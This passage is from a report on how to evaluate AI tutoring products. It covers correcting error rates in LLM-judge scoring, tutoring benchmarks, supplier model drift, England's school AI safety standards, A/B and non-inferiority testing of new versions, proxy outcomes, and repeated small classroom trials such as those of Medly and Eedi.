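If the scoring model flags 5 percent of replies, the corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.68, or about 3 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. With these error rates, the raw figure overstates true rates below about 9 percent and understates those above it. If the scoring model flags 20 percent of the old version's replies and 5 percent of the new one's, the true rates are about 25 and 3 percent, so the improvement is larger than the raw rates suggest.

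The corrected figure has a margin of error, part of which comes from the experts' labels. Suppose the scoring model flags 5 percent of 2,000 replies, and Khan Academy estimated the model's error rates from 100 replies that gave the answer away and 300 acceptable ones that didn't. The method Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend then gives an interval of zero to about 6 percent for the true rate. Having experts label more acceptable replies would narrow that interval, but having the model score many thousands more replies would hardly change it.

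The correction still works if the new version gives away answers more or less often than the old one. It fails if the new version gives them away in ways that the scoring model is worse at recognising, so experts should label some replies from each new version. The correction also can't make up for a weak scoring model. Khan Academy's model for detecting maths errors has a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false negative rate of 41 percent. If it flags 5 percent of conversations, the corrected error rate is zero, because it would flag the same share for a tutor that made no errors.

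The scoring rule can matter more than any of this. Lee, Woo and colleagues gave each simulated pupil a new problem after tutoring and scored the same 2,250 conversations in different ways. The success rate was 42 percent when answers had to match the correct one exactly, and 81 percent when a language model also accepted paraphrases and evidence of sound reasoning. This gap was larger than the combined effects of the tutor's model, its teaching strategy and the information it had about the pupil. Four scoring models came within six points of each other and agreed well with human markers, so the higher figure is more believable. A buyer who sees 80 percent from one developer and 45 percent from another should ask how each of them marked the answers.

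### What tutoring benchmarks measure

Benchmarks are public sets of cases for comparing models. *MathTutorBench* (2025) tests whether a model can solve problems, find and correct mistakes in a pupil's working, and write a helpful reply. It found that models specialised for teaching became worse at solving problems, and that models good at solving problems often taught poorly. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) introduces KMP-Bench, which uses problems for pupils up to about age 14 and scores whole conversations as well as separate skills.

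Some scores are easy to raise without much improvement in teaching. *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (Barlog, Craig and Peng, 2026) rates replies on six scales, mostly by searching for keywords and patterns. The researchers took 62 weak replies, told the models what was missing and asked for new ones. The average score for supporting the pupil step by step rose from 0.07 to 0.35, and the overall score rose in 51 cases. An instructor saw a meaningful improvement in 46. The researchers don't consider their index of six scales validated, and one scale gave all four models the same score because it ignored their replies. Developers could raise their scores in the same way by copying a benchmark's marking scheme into their tutor's instructions.

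Few benchmarks are linked to pupils' results. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) criticises MathTutorBench and a similar benchmark for relying only on scoring models, and proposes one based on learning outcomes. The best evidence so far on whether teaching scores predict learning comes from *StudentBench*, which measured both. Expert tutors ranked the models' lesson plans and practice problems, and a set of rules scored their conversations for behaviours such as asking a student to explain. Anthropic's models did especially well on all three. Yet some models that did poorly on these rankings produced learning gains similar to those of human tutors.

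The rankings may still be useful. Each AI tutor taught only 70 to 100 students in each subject, too few to rank the tutors reliably by how much their students learned, so the study could have missed a modest relationship between the rankings and learning. In maths, students disputed fewer answers from the models whose practice problems experts ranked higher. But students took the final test right after a one-hour session, so the study didn't test whether any of these scores predict lasting learning.

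### Results that change with the date or the software

The same test can give different results a few weeks apart. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini and Coteach, a tool for maths teachers built on Anthropic's Claude, to classify 12 maths tasks by how much thinking they demand. They repeated the test seven weeks later, after Google had released a new version of Gemini.

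| Tool | Correct in October 2025 | Correct seven weeks later | Correct with eight examples added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coteach | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Gemini | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Coteach's fall could easily be chance with so few tasks, and its developer doesn't publish version information that might explain it. Totals can also mislead. Gemini's score stayed the same even though half its outcomes changed, with three tasks going from right to wrong and three from wrong to right.

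Results also depend on the software around the model. *RegulaTutor* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks up a pupil's past work and uses it to choose a teaching approach, and tests it with several models on 1,000 cases. Without the software, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher teaching score than Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.56 against 3.41. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 3.26 and Gemini rose to 3.92, but Gemini also became less accurate at diagnosing pupils' difficulties. A model's benchmark score therefore doesn't reliably predict how a tutor built on it will perform, and a developer has to test the whole configuration.

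A developer that tests only its own updates could miss changes made by the supplier. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that three faults at Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse in August 2025, though the interface that developers use had not changed. One of the faults affected up to 16 percent of requests. In a 2023 comparison, the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent in three months. *Test Before You Deploy* cites this as a change without a new version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the comparison used two different versions, so it is better evidence of what an ordinary update can do.

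A developer can protect itself by running its stored cases on a schedule as well as after each update. It could also use the hourly check designed by Chauvin and colleagues as an alarm, and run the full set of cases whenever it goes off. They estimate that the check would cost 14 cents a year for a model priced like GPT-4.1. It works only if the supplier returns the probabilities behind each word, and only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on one large hosting platform did so.

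### England's product safety standards

England's government has published expectations for this kind of testing. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets safety standards, mainly for developers and suppliers, for products used in schools and colleges. An update on 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

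On design and testing, the Department for Education expects developers to do three things:

- test with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses
- test new versions or models before release to ensure that they comply with the safety standards
- make sure that the product consistently performs as intended.

It repeats the expectation about new versions in its section on security. It also calls for developers to involve children in testing products that children use. A developer that adds or changes features should review the product's stated purpose and tell users if its uses have changed.

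These expectations go further than the evidence frameworks, which have no rule about updates. But the Department doesn't say how many cases or what failure rate would count as "sufficient" testing, so a developer could claim to meet the standard after testing ten conversations. The Department also doesn't ask developers to publish their test results. A school could ask them for the number of cases, the failures and the date of the last test.

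The new section on cognitive development treats giving away answers as a safety matter. Products should not provide final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Fennel, the invented tutor that began showing a worked solution whenever a pupil asked, would no longer comply. The Department allows exceptions, such as for reviewing earlier knowledge, so a scoring model that flagged every worked example would be too strict.

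Some of the standards need longer test cases than Khan Academy's, which each cover a single reply. The Department expects filters to work throughout a conversation, and products to detect patterns such as repeated refusals to end a session. It also expects developers to publish a plan for the product's effect on children's development, with outcome measures and review dates. This is the closest the standards come to covering learning, but it applies to the whole product, not to each version.

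### Why a pass is not evidence of learning

A stored conversation ends with the tutor's reply, so it can't show what a pupil would have done next. Some developers run longer tests by using a language model to play the pupil. Adak and colleagues warn that simulated pupils can show false confusion, reveal knowledge they shouldn't have or learn at an unrealistic rate. These faults tend to make a tutor look better than it is.

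Real pupils may also respond differently to tutors that get similar ratings. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 10,235 code submissions from university students in an introductory course, along with the feedback from two AI tutors used in different semesters. Students acted on one tutor's feedback substantially more often than the other's, but ratings of the feedback's teaching quality did not show this difference. Each semester had different students, which may explain part of the gap.

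Whether better replies lead to better exam results is even less certain. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 14,637 replies to 203 university students by how much of the work they did for the student. Adding this measure to students' earlier marks and the kinds of messages they sent explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation in exam scores, and the increase was not statistically significant. But more than 95 percent of the replies gave an explanation or a full solution, so the study provides little evidence about tutors that leave more of the work to the student.

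Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, only ten measured what people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

A good set of stored test cases would have shown that the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial, which lowered exam scores, gave away solutions. The guided version would probably have passed the same tests, but it didn't raise scores.

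## Comparing a new version with the old one in live use

A tutor that passes its stored test cases may still work badly with pupils, so developers usually give the new version to a randomly chosen group of users while the rest keep the old one. Software companies call this an A/B test. Both groups practise in the same weeks, so a holiday or an approaching exam affects them equally.

Both groups in an A/B test have a tutor, so the test estimates T(new) − T(old), the difference between the versions' effects. It can't show whether either version is better than no tutor. Most A/B tests last a week or two and measure something the software can record at once, such as whether the pupil gets the next question right.

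### Assigning conversations or pupils

The software can pick a version at random for each conversation or for each pupil. Khan Academy usually randomizes by conversation, because a week of use includes far more conversations than pupils. It randomizes by pupil when it makes a large change to the interface, since an interface that kept changing would confuse people.

The test measures different effects depending on whether the software assigns each conversation or each pupil to a version. Suppose a conversation with the new version raises a pupil's chance of getting the next question right by d percentage points. Suppose also that pupils learn more or less from earlier conversations with the new version than with the old one, which changes that chance by a further c points. If the software assigns conversations, pupils in both kinds of conversation have had the same mix of versions before,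 on average, so the effect of earlier conversations cancels and the test measures d. If it assigns pupils, one group has used only the new version and the other only the old one, so the test measures d + c.

So a test that assigns each conversation, rather than each pupil, to a version can miss what pupils retain. For example, a new version that gives fuller hints might raise scores by 2 points on the question right after a conversation but lower them by 3 points in later sessions among pupils who have come to rely on the hints. A test by conversation would show a gain of 2 points, and the developer would adopt the version, even though a test by pupil would show a loss of 1 point.

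Pupils also carry habits between versions. A pupil who got the old version to reveal an answer in the morning will try the same approach on the new version in the afternoon. If a pupil has used both versions, their score in May can't be used to compare them, because it reflects both.

Assigning pupils rather than conversations to versions makes the estimates less precise. Conversations by the same pupil tend to resemble one another, as pupils in the same school do, so the analysis needs the same correction for clustering. With ten conversations per pupil, and a fifth of the variation lying between pupils, the variance of an estimate is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as it would be if the conversations were independent. Udeshi and colleagues compute all their measures per conversation. If they don't make this correction when they assign pupils, their margins of error are too narrow, by a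 factor of about 1.7 in this example.

Assigning pupils individually also has problems, because classmates tell each other how to get answers out of a tutor, and a teacher with both versions in one room may change the lesson for everybody. Assigning whole classes avoids these problems but needs many more pupils.

When the software assigns each conversation to a version, each version should also receive its planned share. Khan Academy checks this in every such test, because an unexpected imbalance usually points to a fault in the assignment. When the software assigns pupils instead, the number of conversations is one of the test's results, since pupils will have fewer conversations with a tutor that annoys them.

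### Khan Academy's experiments

Khan Academy's main measure for practice exercises is next-question success, which is how often pupils who have talked to Khanmigo during an exercise get the next question in that exercise right, in the same session and without asking Khanmigo again. Khan Academy also has a language model rate pupils' cognitive engagement. The table shows percentage changes from the old version, with 95 percent margins of error. A dash means that Udeshi and colleagues list no significant change.

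| Change to Khanmigo | Final answers given away | Next-question success | Cognitive engagement | Length of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reply moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | −96.7 ± 4.7 | – | – | +9.9 ± 2.1 |
| Math Agent moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | – | +3.4 ± 3.4 | +19.3 ± 12.1 | −3.5 ± 1.8 |
| Less guidance from the Math Agent | −85.5 ± 5.6 | – | −18.1 ± 7.5 | +7.7 ± 2.3 |
| Tutor told the pupil's level in the skill | −55.2 ± 7.4 | – | – | +2.8 ± 1.7 |
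| Tutor told the pupil's level in earlier skills, and offers a review | – | +2.7 ± 2.5 | – | – |
| Tutor told the pupil's recent attempts | – | +3.4 ± 3.8 | – | +2.5 ± 2.7 |

The same model change had different effects in different parts of the tutor. In the main reply, GPT-4.1 nearly stopped the tutor from giving away answers (the margin is best read as a fall of at least 92 percent, since a fall of more than 100 percent is impossible) and made conversations longer. In the Math Agent, it made conversations slightly shorter and pupils more engaged. A developer who says only that the tutor "now uses GPT-4.1" hasn't given a school enough information to guess the effects.

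Khan Academy called its test of a new model for the main reply a "do no harm" test, meaning that it would launch the new model if it matched the old one. The paper doesn't say how close the two had to be to count as matching. It reports no significant change in next-question success but omits the estimate and its confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether the new model was equally good or the test was too imprecise to detect a loss.

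The hardest result to interpret came from cutting the Math Agent's guidance, which reduced both answer-giving and cognitive engagement. Udeshi and colleagues think that pupils who could no longer get the answer kept asking for it, which lowers the engagement rating even if the tutor is doing the right thing. That is plausible, but they base it on reading conversations, and the test found no significant change in next-question success that might settle the matter. The blog post *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* gives a more favourable account of what appears to be the same change. It reports that answer-giving fell by 50 percent and mathematical accuracy held steady, but doesn't mention the fall in engagement.

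According to the blog post, Khan Academy's testing software calculates a "chance to win", the probability that the new version is better on a given measure. Khan Academy launches the change if this probability exceeds 95 percent and no other important measure gets worse. This rule makes it easy to accept small gains. The change that told the tutor about recent attempts passed, although its margin of error in the table is larger than the gain, so the true effect could be zero.

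A threshold like this will also let through some changes that do nothing. If none of the changes in 40 experiments affected next-question success, about two would still pass on that measure by chance. Versions that pass also tend to have been lucky, so their measured gains are on average larger than their real ones. Udeshi and colleagues put the combined gain over five months at 10 percent for next-question success and 14 percent for cognitive engagement. They don't explain whether they compared the latest version with the one from five months earlier or added up the separate results, which would overstate the gain.

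Khan Academy's tests have wide margins of error even with very large numbers of conversations. The test of giving the tutor information about earlier skills covered 1.36 million conversations and had a margin of 2.5 percent. That is about 1.5 percentage points if pupils got about 60 percent of next questions right before the change, which would fit the figures Khan Academy gives elsewhere. Two equal groups of 680,000 scored conversations would give a margin of only 0.17 points, while about 8,000 per version would give 1.5 points. The most likely reason for the wide margin is that few conversations are scored, because the pupil must go on to attempt another question alone in the same session. An unequal split between versions would also widen the margin.

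Pupils find new ways to get answers after each change, so a test that ends after two weeks measures the effect before most of them have adapted. Keeping some pupils on the old version for two more months would show how much of the gain lasts.

### Testing that a new version is no worse

Developers often replace a model because the supplier is withdrawing it or because another is cheaper. They then need only to check that the new version is not much worse than the old one, and a non-inferiority test is designed for this. The developer first states a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and then runs the comparison. The new version passes if even a pessimistic estimate of its loss is smaller than the margin.

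Let D be the new version's average test score minus the old version's, in SD, and let δ be the margin. With n pupils per version, the standard error of D is √(2/n). The new version passes at the one-sided 5 percent level if

D − 1.645 × √(2/n) > −δ.

If the new version is truly worse by exactly δ, it will pass only 5 percent of the time. The developer also wants a version that is truly as good to have an 80 percent chance of passing (80 percent power). For that, δ must equal 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, which gives

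n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / δ² ≈ 12.4 / δ².

Halving the margin quadruples the number of pupils needed. A pre-test that correlates 0.7 with the final test explains 49 percent of the variation in scores, so adjusting for it reduces the number needed to 51 percent. Assigning whole classes of 25 pupils multiplies the number by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 if a tenth of the remaining variation is between classes.

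| Margin (SD) | Pupils per version | With a pre-test | With a pre-test, assigning whole classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,950 | 2,520 | 8,580 (343 classes) |
| 0.10 | 1,240 | 630 | 2,150 (86 classes) |
| 0.25 | 200 | 100 | 340 (14 classes) |

These figures assume that the two versions are equally good and that every pupil takes the final test. If the new version is really 0.02 SD worse, a margin of 0.05 SD leaves only 0.03 SD to spare, and the first figure in the table rises from 4,950 to about 13,700. If it is 0.05 SD better, 1,240 pupils are enough.

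The usual test for a difference can't replace a non-inferiority test. Suppose a developer gives each version to 100 pupils and the new one scores 0.10 SD lower. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.38 to 0.18, so the difference isn't significant, and the developer might announce that the update did no harm. But the new version fails the non-inferiority test even with a margin of 0.25 SD, because the pessimistic estimate is a loss of 0.33 SD. A developer can improve its chances of passing a "no significant harm" rule by testing fewer pupils, whereas it has to test more to pass a non-inferiority rule.

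The largest loss allowed in a new version should depend on how much the tutor achieves. If a new version of Khanmigo did 0.05 SD worse than the old one, most of the yearly gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD that Oreopoulos and Low found would be gone. Ruling out a loss of more than 0.03 SD, half the smaller figure, would take about 13,700 pupils per version, or roughly 27,000 in all. Few districts have that many pupils using one tutor, though a large developer does.

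Short comparisons make small losses harder to detect. A loss of 0.05 SD over a 36-week school year is about 0.006 SD over four weeks, if learning builds up evenly. Ruling out a loss that small with an ordinary school test would take about 400,000 pupils per version. A test on the topics taught in those four weeks would be far more sensitive, as the 0.33 SD effect in Medly's four-week trial suggests, but it would measure something narrower than a district's yearly test. A developer that wants an answer in two weeks has to use a narrow test or a quick measure from the software.

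### Losses that add up

A new version can pass a non-inferiority test and still be slightly worse than the old one. If a developer tests each version only against the one before it, with a margin of 0.05 SD, ten updates could lose up to 0.5 SD in total without failing a test. Statisticians in drug trials call this biocreep.

Ten updates are very unlikely to lose the full 0.5 SD, because a version that is truly 0.05 SD worse passes only one time in 20. Small losses are a greater danger. With 4,950 pupils per version, a version that is truly 0.01 SD worse passes about 63 percent of the time, and one that is 0.02 SD worse passes about 44 percent of the time. Ten updates that each passed but lost 0.01 SD would together lose 0.1 SD, more than Khanmigo's whole yearly gain.

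The remedy is to keep an old version in use for comparison. The developer leaves a randomly chosen group of pupils on the version from the start of the year, gives everyone else the updates, and compares the two groups at the end of the year. This comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates, including any effects from combinations of changes that nobody tested together. It needs 1,240 pupils in each group to rule out a loss of 0.10 SD, before the adjustments above. Pupils must stay in their groups all year, so the software has to assign a version to each pupil rather than to each conversation.

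Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. A comparison group that started on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 in September will lose its version when OpenAI shuts those models down in January. Pupils kept on an old version may also miss real improvements, which is a reason to keep the group small and draw a new one each year. A second comparison group could do the same exercises without a conversational tutor. No supplier can withdraw that option, and comparing the tutor's users with this group measures the effect of the current version, which is what buyers want to know.

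### Thirteen tutors on one exam

*StudentBench* is the closest thing to a public A/B test of tutoring models that ends with a proper test. Handshake AI, part of an American careers platform for students, ran it over two months in summer 2026, adding new AI tutors as they became available. After exclusions, it covers 2,383 adults with a median age of 21. Each took a 27-question practice test for the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam, and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then had an hour with one of 13 AI tutors or a human tutor, while a control group watched videos unrelated to the exam. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a second test with new questions matched to the first.

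Within each subject, all the AI tutors had the same written instructions and differed only in the model and how long the software let it reason. Comparing two of them is therefore like comparing a tutor before and after a change of model.

The 12 AI tutors that taught both the mathematics and the verbal section raised scores by 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points. Students with human tutors gained 14.9 points and the control group gained 7.8. The AI tutors' gains did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.755). Each tutor's average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so even if all 12 were equally good, the best and worst would typically differ by about 3.9 points. The observed gap is the same size, so the ranking may be pure chance.

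The results can still show how real updates would do in a non-inferiority test. The table uses the study's margin of 0.25 SD (4.09 percentage points) and treats the tutors' averages as independent.

| Update | Change in gain (points) | Change (SD) | Pessimistic estimate (SD) | Passes a 0.25 margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash | −2.2 | −0.13 | −0.31 | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash | +2.0 | +0.12 | −0.04 | Yes |
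| Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash | −0.2 | −0.01 | −0.18 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | −3.4 | −0.21 | −0.40 | No |

Newer models did not reliably teach better. Opus 4.8 at its longest reasoning setting had the highest average, and Opus 5 had one of the lowest. But a failed test doesn't prove that Opus 5 is worse, since the ordinary 95 percent interval for the difference just includes zero. With about 160 sessions per tutor, the study could rule out only large losses, so a developer would have to decide whether to keep the old model while collecting more data.

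A margin of 0.25 SD is generous given the study's results. Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 points more than the control group, after adjustment for first-test scores. A new version could lose two thirds of that advantage (4.09 points) and still pass.

The margin looks even more generous next to Khanmigo's yearly gain, although the units differ. *StudentBench* divides by the SD of students' gains between two tests, about 16.4 points. Oreopoulos and Low divide by the SD of end-of-term scores among all pupils of the same grade in the schools they studied. Scores on the first GRE test had an SD of about 20 points, so in units closer to theirs the margin is about 0.20, still around three times Khanmigo's gain. The comparison remains rough because the margin concerns an hour of exam coaching for adults and an immediate test, while Khanmigo's gain concerns a year of remedial lessons for children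 and a broad test.

The study's method of assigning students could mislead a buyer choosing between an old and a new model. The software assigned each new student at random among the AI tutors with the fewest students so far, so a model that joined late would receive most of the new students until it caught up. Its students would therefore have taken part later in the summer than those of older models. If students in August differed from students in June, the difference would look like a difference between models. Splitting new students equally between the newest model and an established one would avoid this.

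The researchers also removed students who hardly used their AI tutor, for instance those who sent fewer than three messages. This excluded 15 percent of otherwise eligible sessions with Opus 5 and 3 percent of those with Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a tutor puts students off, excluding them removes students it failed and makes its average look better than it should. Putting these sessions back shifted the tutors' average gains in either subject by at most about 1.3 points, some up and some down, so the exclusion probably matters little here. A developer comparing two versions should still count every student it assigned to either one, as a trial does.

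### Whether quick measures predict learning

Next-question success, cognitive engagement and conversation length are proxy outcomes, quick measures that stand in for lasting learning. Udeshi and colleagues justify theirs by reasoning that a good tutor makes pupils think, thinking builds skill, and skill raises standardized test scores. A proxy is useful for choosing between versions if a version that raises it also raises later test scores by a roughly predictable amount. A correlation between the proxy and test scores among pupils isn't enough.

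In Medly's trial, Harrison and colleagues found that each extra question a pupil answered in the tutor was associated with 0.18 more marks on the final test (interval 0.13 to 0.22), after adjustment for earlier attainment. But keen pupils answer more questions and also revise more in other ways, so an update that got each pupil to answer ten more questions might not add 1.8 marks. Harrison and colleagues do not treat the correlation as causal.

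The best test of such proxies comes from a randomized experiment. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), the companion to the Khanmigo trial that Oreopoulos and Low mention, studied more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, taught by just under 100 teachers. Pupils spent one class period practising on NUMI, a platform the researchers had built. About a week later they took a four-question test, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they had not.

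The software randomly assigned each pupil to one of two rules for when they could leave an exercise. The stricter rule required three correct answers in a row. The software also gave half the pupils an AI tutor that suggested first steps and helped them work through their mistakes, while the other half saw a worked solution after a mistake.

The stricter rule raised the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but its effect on the test a week later was close to zero. Many learning platforms treat a run of correct answers as mastery. A developer that judged updates this way would have counted the stricter rule as a large improvement, although it taught pupils little or nothing more. Some pupils may have guessed until they had a run, or understood the method that day and then forgotten it.

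The AI tutor's result is more encouraging. Among pupils under the stricter rule, it raised the chance of getting the next attempt right after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points. A week later, 40.2 percent of pupils with the tutor correctly answered the question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0 percent without it, a difference of 3.1 points that was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised, so the tutor probably did help with what they had practised.

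On these figures, each extra point of quick success came with about a third of a point a week later in one case and no gain in the other. The first ratio is uncertain because the AI tutor also changed which pupils made mistakes, and the 8.5 points compare only those who did. A developer therefore can't use a fixed rate to convert a gain in a proxy into a gain in learning. It could find out how well its own proxy predicts later learning by adding a short unaided test a week later to some of its A/B tests and comparing the results. Those tests would have to be large, since even with thousands of pupils the margin of error on that single question was about 3.3 points either way.

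Gains on quick tests sometimes last. Contractor and Reyes found a gain on an immediate test that mostly lasted a week, but the immediate test covered the whole topic, which is more demanding than asking one more question of the same kind.

Engagement has a weaker record as a sign of learning. In *When More Engagement Doesn't Mean More Learning*, Barth, Thorgeirsson and colleagues (2026) gave 1,059 students in an introductory programming course three AI tutors in turn over six weeks. Two had instructions based on theories of learning, including the framework behind Khan Academy's engagement rating. Students worked longer, wrote longer messages and contributed more of their own ideas with these two than with the plainer third tutor, but the researchers found no significant difference on the four outcomes they had chosen in advance. Because each student used all three tutors, lasting effects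 of one could have spilled over into the next. Adak and colleagues cite a similar case, the tutor Ruffle&Riley, which students found more engaging than reading but learned no more from in the short term.

*StudentBench* suggests that an update can noticeably change how much students write and have almost no effect on what they learn. In its mathematics sessions, replies that took ten seconds longer were associated with 5.19 fewer messages from the student. Ten more messages were associated with 0.52 more practice problems solved correctly at the first attempt, and ten more correct problems with a score gain 5.62 points larger. All three links are statistically significant. Multiplied together, they imply that a tutor ten seconds slower would lower the gain by about 0.15 points (0.01 SD), compared with a typical gain of 14 points. These are correlations, though, and slow replies could do harm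 in other ways.

A proxy can also rise while learning falls, as it did when the Turkish pupils copied plain GPT-4's answers. Khan Academy guards against this by counting only next questions that pupils attempt without Khanmigo's help. But the version that offered a review of earlier skills sometimes showed a worked example before the pupil tried the main question, and a pupil can copy its steps on the next question without understanding why they work. Next-question success rose by 2.7 percent with that version, but only a later test could show whether pupils understood the steps or just imitated them.

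Counting only unaided attempts creates a different problem, because the version itself influences who makes one. Suppose that after 100 conversations with the old version, 80 pupils try the next question alone and 48 get it right, a success rate of 60 percent. The new version is more demanding, and after 100 conversations with it, 20 more pupils, most of them weaker, stop practising or go straight back to the tutor. Of the 60 who still try alone, 39 succeed. The success rate rises to 65 percent, even though the number of pupils who get the question right by themselves falls from 48 to 39. A developer can catch this by reporting successes per conversation alongside the success rate.

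## Repeating trials as the product changes

Only a trial in which one group goes without the tutor can show whether pupils do better with it, and each update makes the trial's result a little less relevant. Several researchers therefore propose a series of trials instead of a single large one. They differ on how big each trial should be and what a developer should do between trials.

### The Medly trial

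Harrison and colleagues designed their trial of Medly so that other teachers could repeat it. They call the method a micro-RCT, a short randomized trial that teachers run in ordinary lessons. Their evaluation combined 39 of these, each with about 24 pupils and all following one plan.

The pupils were 13 to 15 years old and had already studied the topic in class: photosynthesis and respiration in biology, electrolysis in chemistry, or atomic structure in physics. After they took a 30-minute test, an online platform called WhatWorked Teachers randomly assigned each pupil to a group. For four weeks, the Medly group did one activity of about half an hour each week. Medly marked their written answers against the exam board's criteria and adjusted the difficulty. The other pupils spent half an hour a week revising the same topic with anything except Medly, and the software kept them out of the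 relevant lessons.

The final test had five questions worth 35 marks. It covered the same ideas as the first test with different questions, none of which appeared in Medly during the trial. An AI system marked the answers, and the class teacher checked the marks and could change them.

| Subject | Pupils at the start | Pupils at the end | Gain from Medly in marks (95% interval) | Effect size in SD (95% interval) |
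|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 505 | 312 | 2.93 (1.03 to 4.83) | 0.31 (0.11 to 0.51) |
| Chemistry | 275 | 217 | 1.95 (0.38 to 3.52) | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.58) |
| Biology | 149 | 115 | 2.93 (1.14 to 4.71) | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.84) |
| All | 929 | 644 | 2.56 (1.39 to 3.73) | 0.33 (0.18 to 0.48) |

Biology pupils gained exactly as many marks as physics pupils, but biology seems to have the largest effect because its scores were less spread out, with an SD of about 5.6 marks against 9.5 in physics. Anyone who combines many small trials will run into this problem, because the spread of scores differs between groups of pupils. Dividing every gain by one agreed SD avoids it.

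The 0.33 SD effect comes from four weeks of practice on one topic and a test that closely matched the practice, so a buyer can't compare it directly with Khanmigo's much smaller effect on a broad standardized test. Medly also commissioned and paid for the evaluation, and recruited the schools from those already using its platform. Harrison and colleagues call the result a provisional signal that needs replication.

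### Signal, replication and accumulation

Harrison and colleagues expect evidence to build up in stages. The first trial gives a signal, and later trials check whether the effect recurs with other pupils, schools, topics and versions. With enough trials, evaluators can study the spread of effects and ask which versions or teaching methods are associated with larger ones. Harrison and colleagues want every estimate to stay visible because an average can hide a version that failed. They would also use each trial to improve the next. For example, some Medly pupils had trouble logging in on their phones, and a second trial could test whether fixing that raises scores.

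A trial in one class gives a teacher only a rough estimate. With 12 pupils in each group and a pre-test that correlates 0.7 with the final test, the 95 percent interval is about 0.57 SD either side of the estimate. Combining ten such trials narrows it to about 0.18 SD, which is enough to distinguish an effect of 0.33 SD from zero, but not one of 0.15 SD. Higgins, in *How micro-randomised control trials can generate rapid evidence on classroom practice*, suggests ten or more repetitions, and is rather optimistic about how certain the average would then be. He helped to found What Worked Education, which evaluated Medly, so he has an interest in the method. But he recommends it for small questions, such as which homework format works better, and whether to buy a tutor is a larger question.

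One test of whether teachers can run these trials is a pilot in 15 English primary schools, funded by the Education Endowment Foundation and described on its *WhatWorked Teachers* page. Teachers tested a six-week spelling programme, and the platform handled the random assignment and generated the report. Every teacher who gave the first test also gave the last one. The pooled effect for one version of the programme was 0.27 SD, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.51, so even the combined result was imprecise. Some teachers struggled to interpret effect sizes and confidence intervals, which is a worry if a head teacher acts on the report for a single class.

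More teachers in the pilot chose to assign whole classes than individual pupils. With only one class in each group, a trial can't separate the programme's effect from the teacher's. Assigning individual pupils avoids that problem, but teachers who did so had trouble with staffing, timetables and keeping the two groups apart. Individual assignment is easier in a trial of an AI tutor because the software can be available to some pupils in a class and not to others, as Medly was.

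Repeating a trial across versions also requires a record of which version each trial tested. Harrison and colleagues argue for this, but their paper doesn't name Medly's language models or give a version number or the dates when pupils used it. Unless Medly kept those records, a second trial could show that the effect had changed without showing what had changed in the product.

### Series already under way

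Eedi is making each trial of its AI tutor larger than the last, starting from the 165 pupils of its 2025 trial with Google. Eedi's *Launched* announces a second, 12-week trial in spring 2026 with 1,525 pupils aged 12 to 15 in ten schools. The main outcome is a commercial standardized test, STAR Maths, and each pupil stays in one of four groups throughout:

- practice questions and recorded videos, with no tutor
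- an AI tutor that receives the question and the pupil's likely misconception
- the same AI tutor with more information about the pupil, such as earlier results
- a human tutor without AI.

Human tutors check every message from the AI. The two AI groups are in effect two versions of one tutor, so the trial can compare the versions with each other and with no tutor. Comparing the versions with each other is harder. In the trial's registration, Brazão (2026, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*) planned for 1,200 pupils and estimated a 58.6 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups. The trial could therefore easily have missed an improvement larger than Khanmigo's effect over a full year, although the extra pupils help.

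Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none had appeared by early December. Meanwhile, its next trial, *Bridging the Gap*, covers the 2026–27 school year, with about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes. The series may also be hard to follow in the public registry. Brazão's entry describes the second trial as an extension of the first, but its field for earlier work states that the trial doesn't extend any prior trial.

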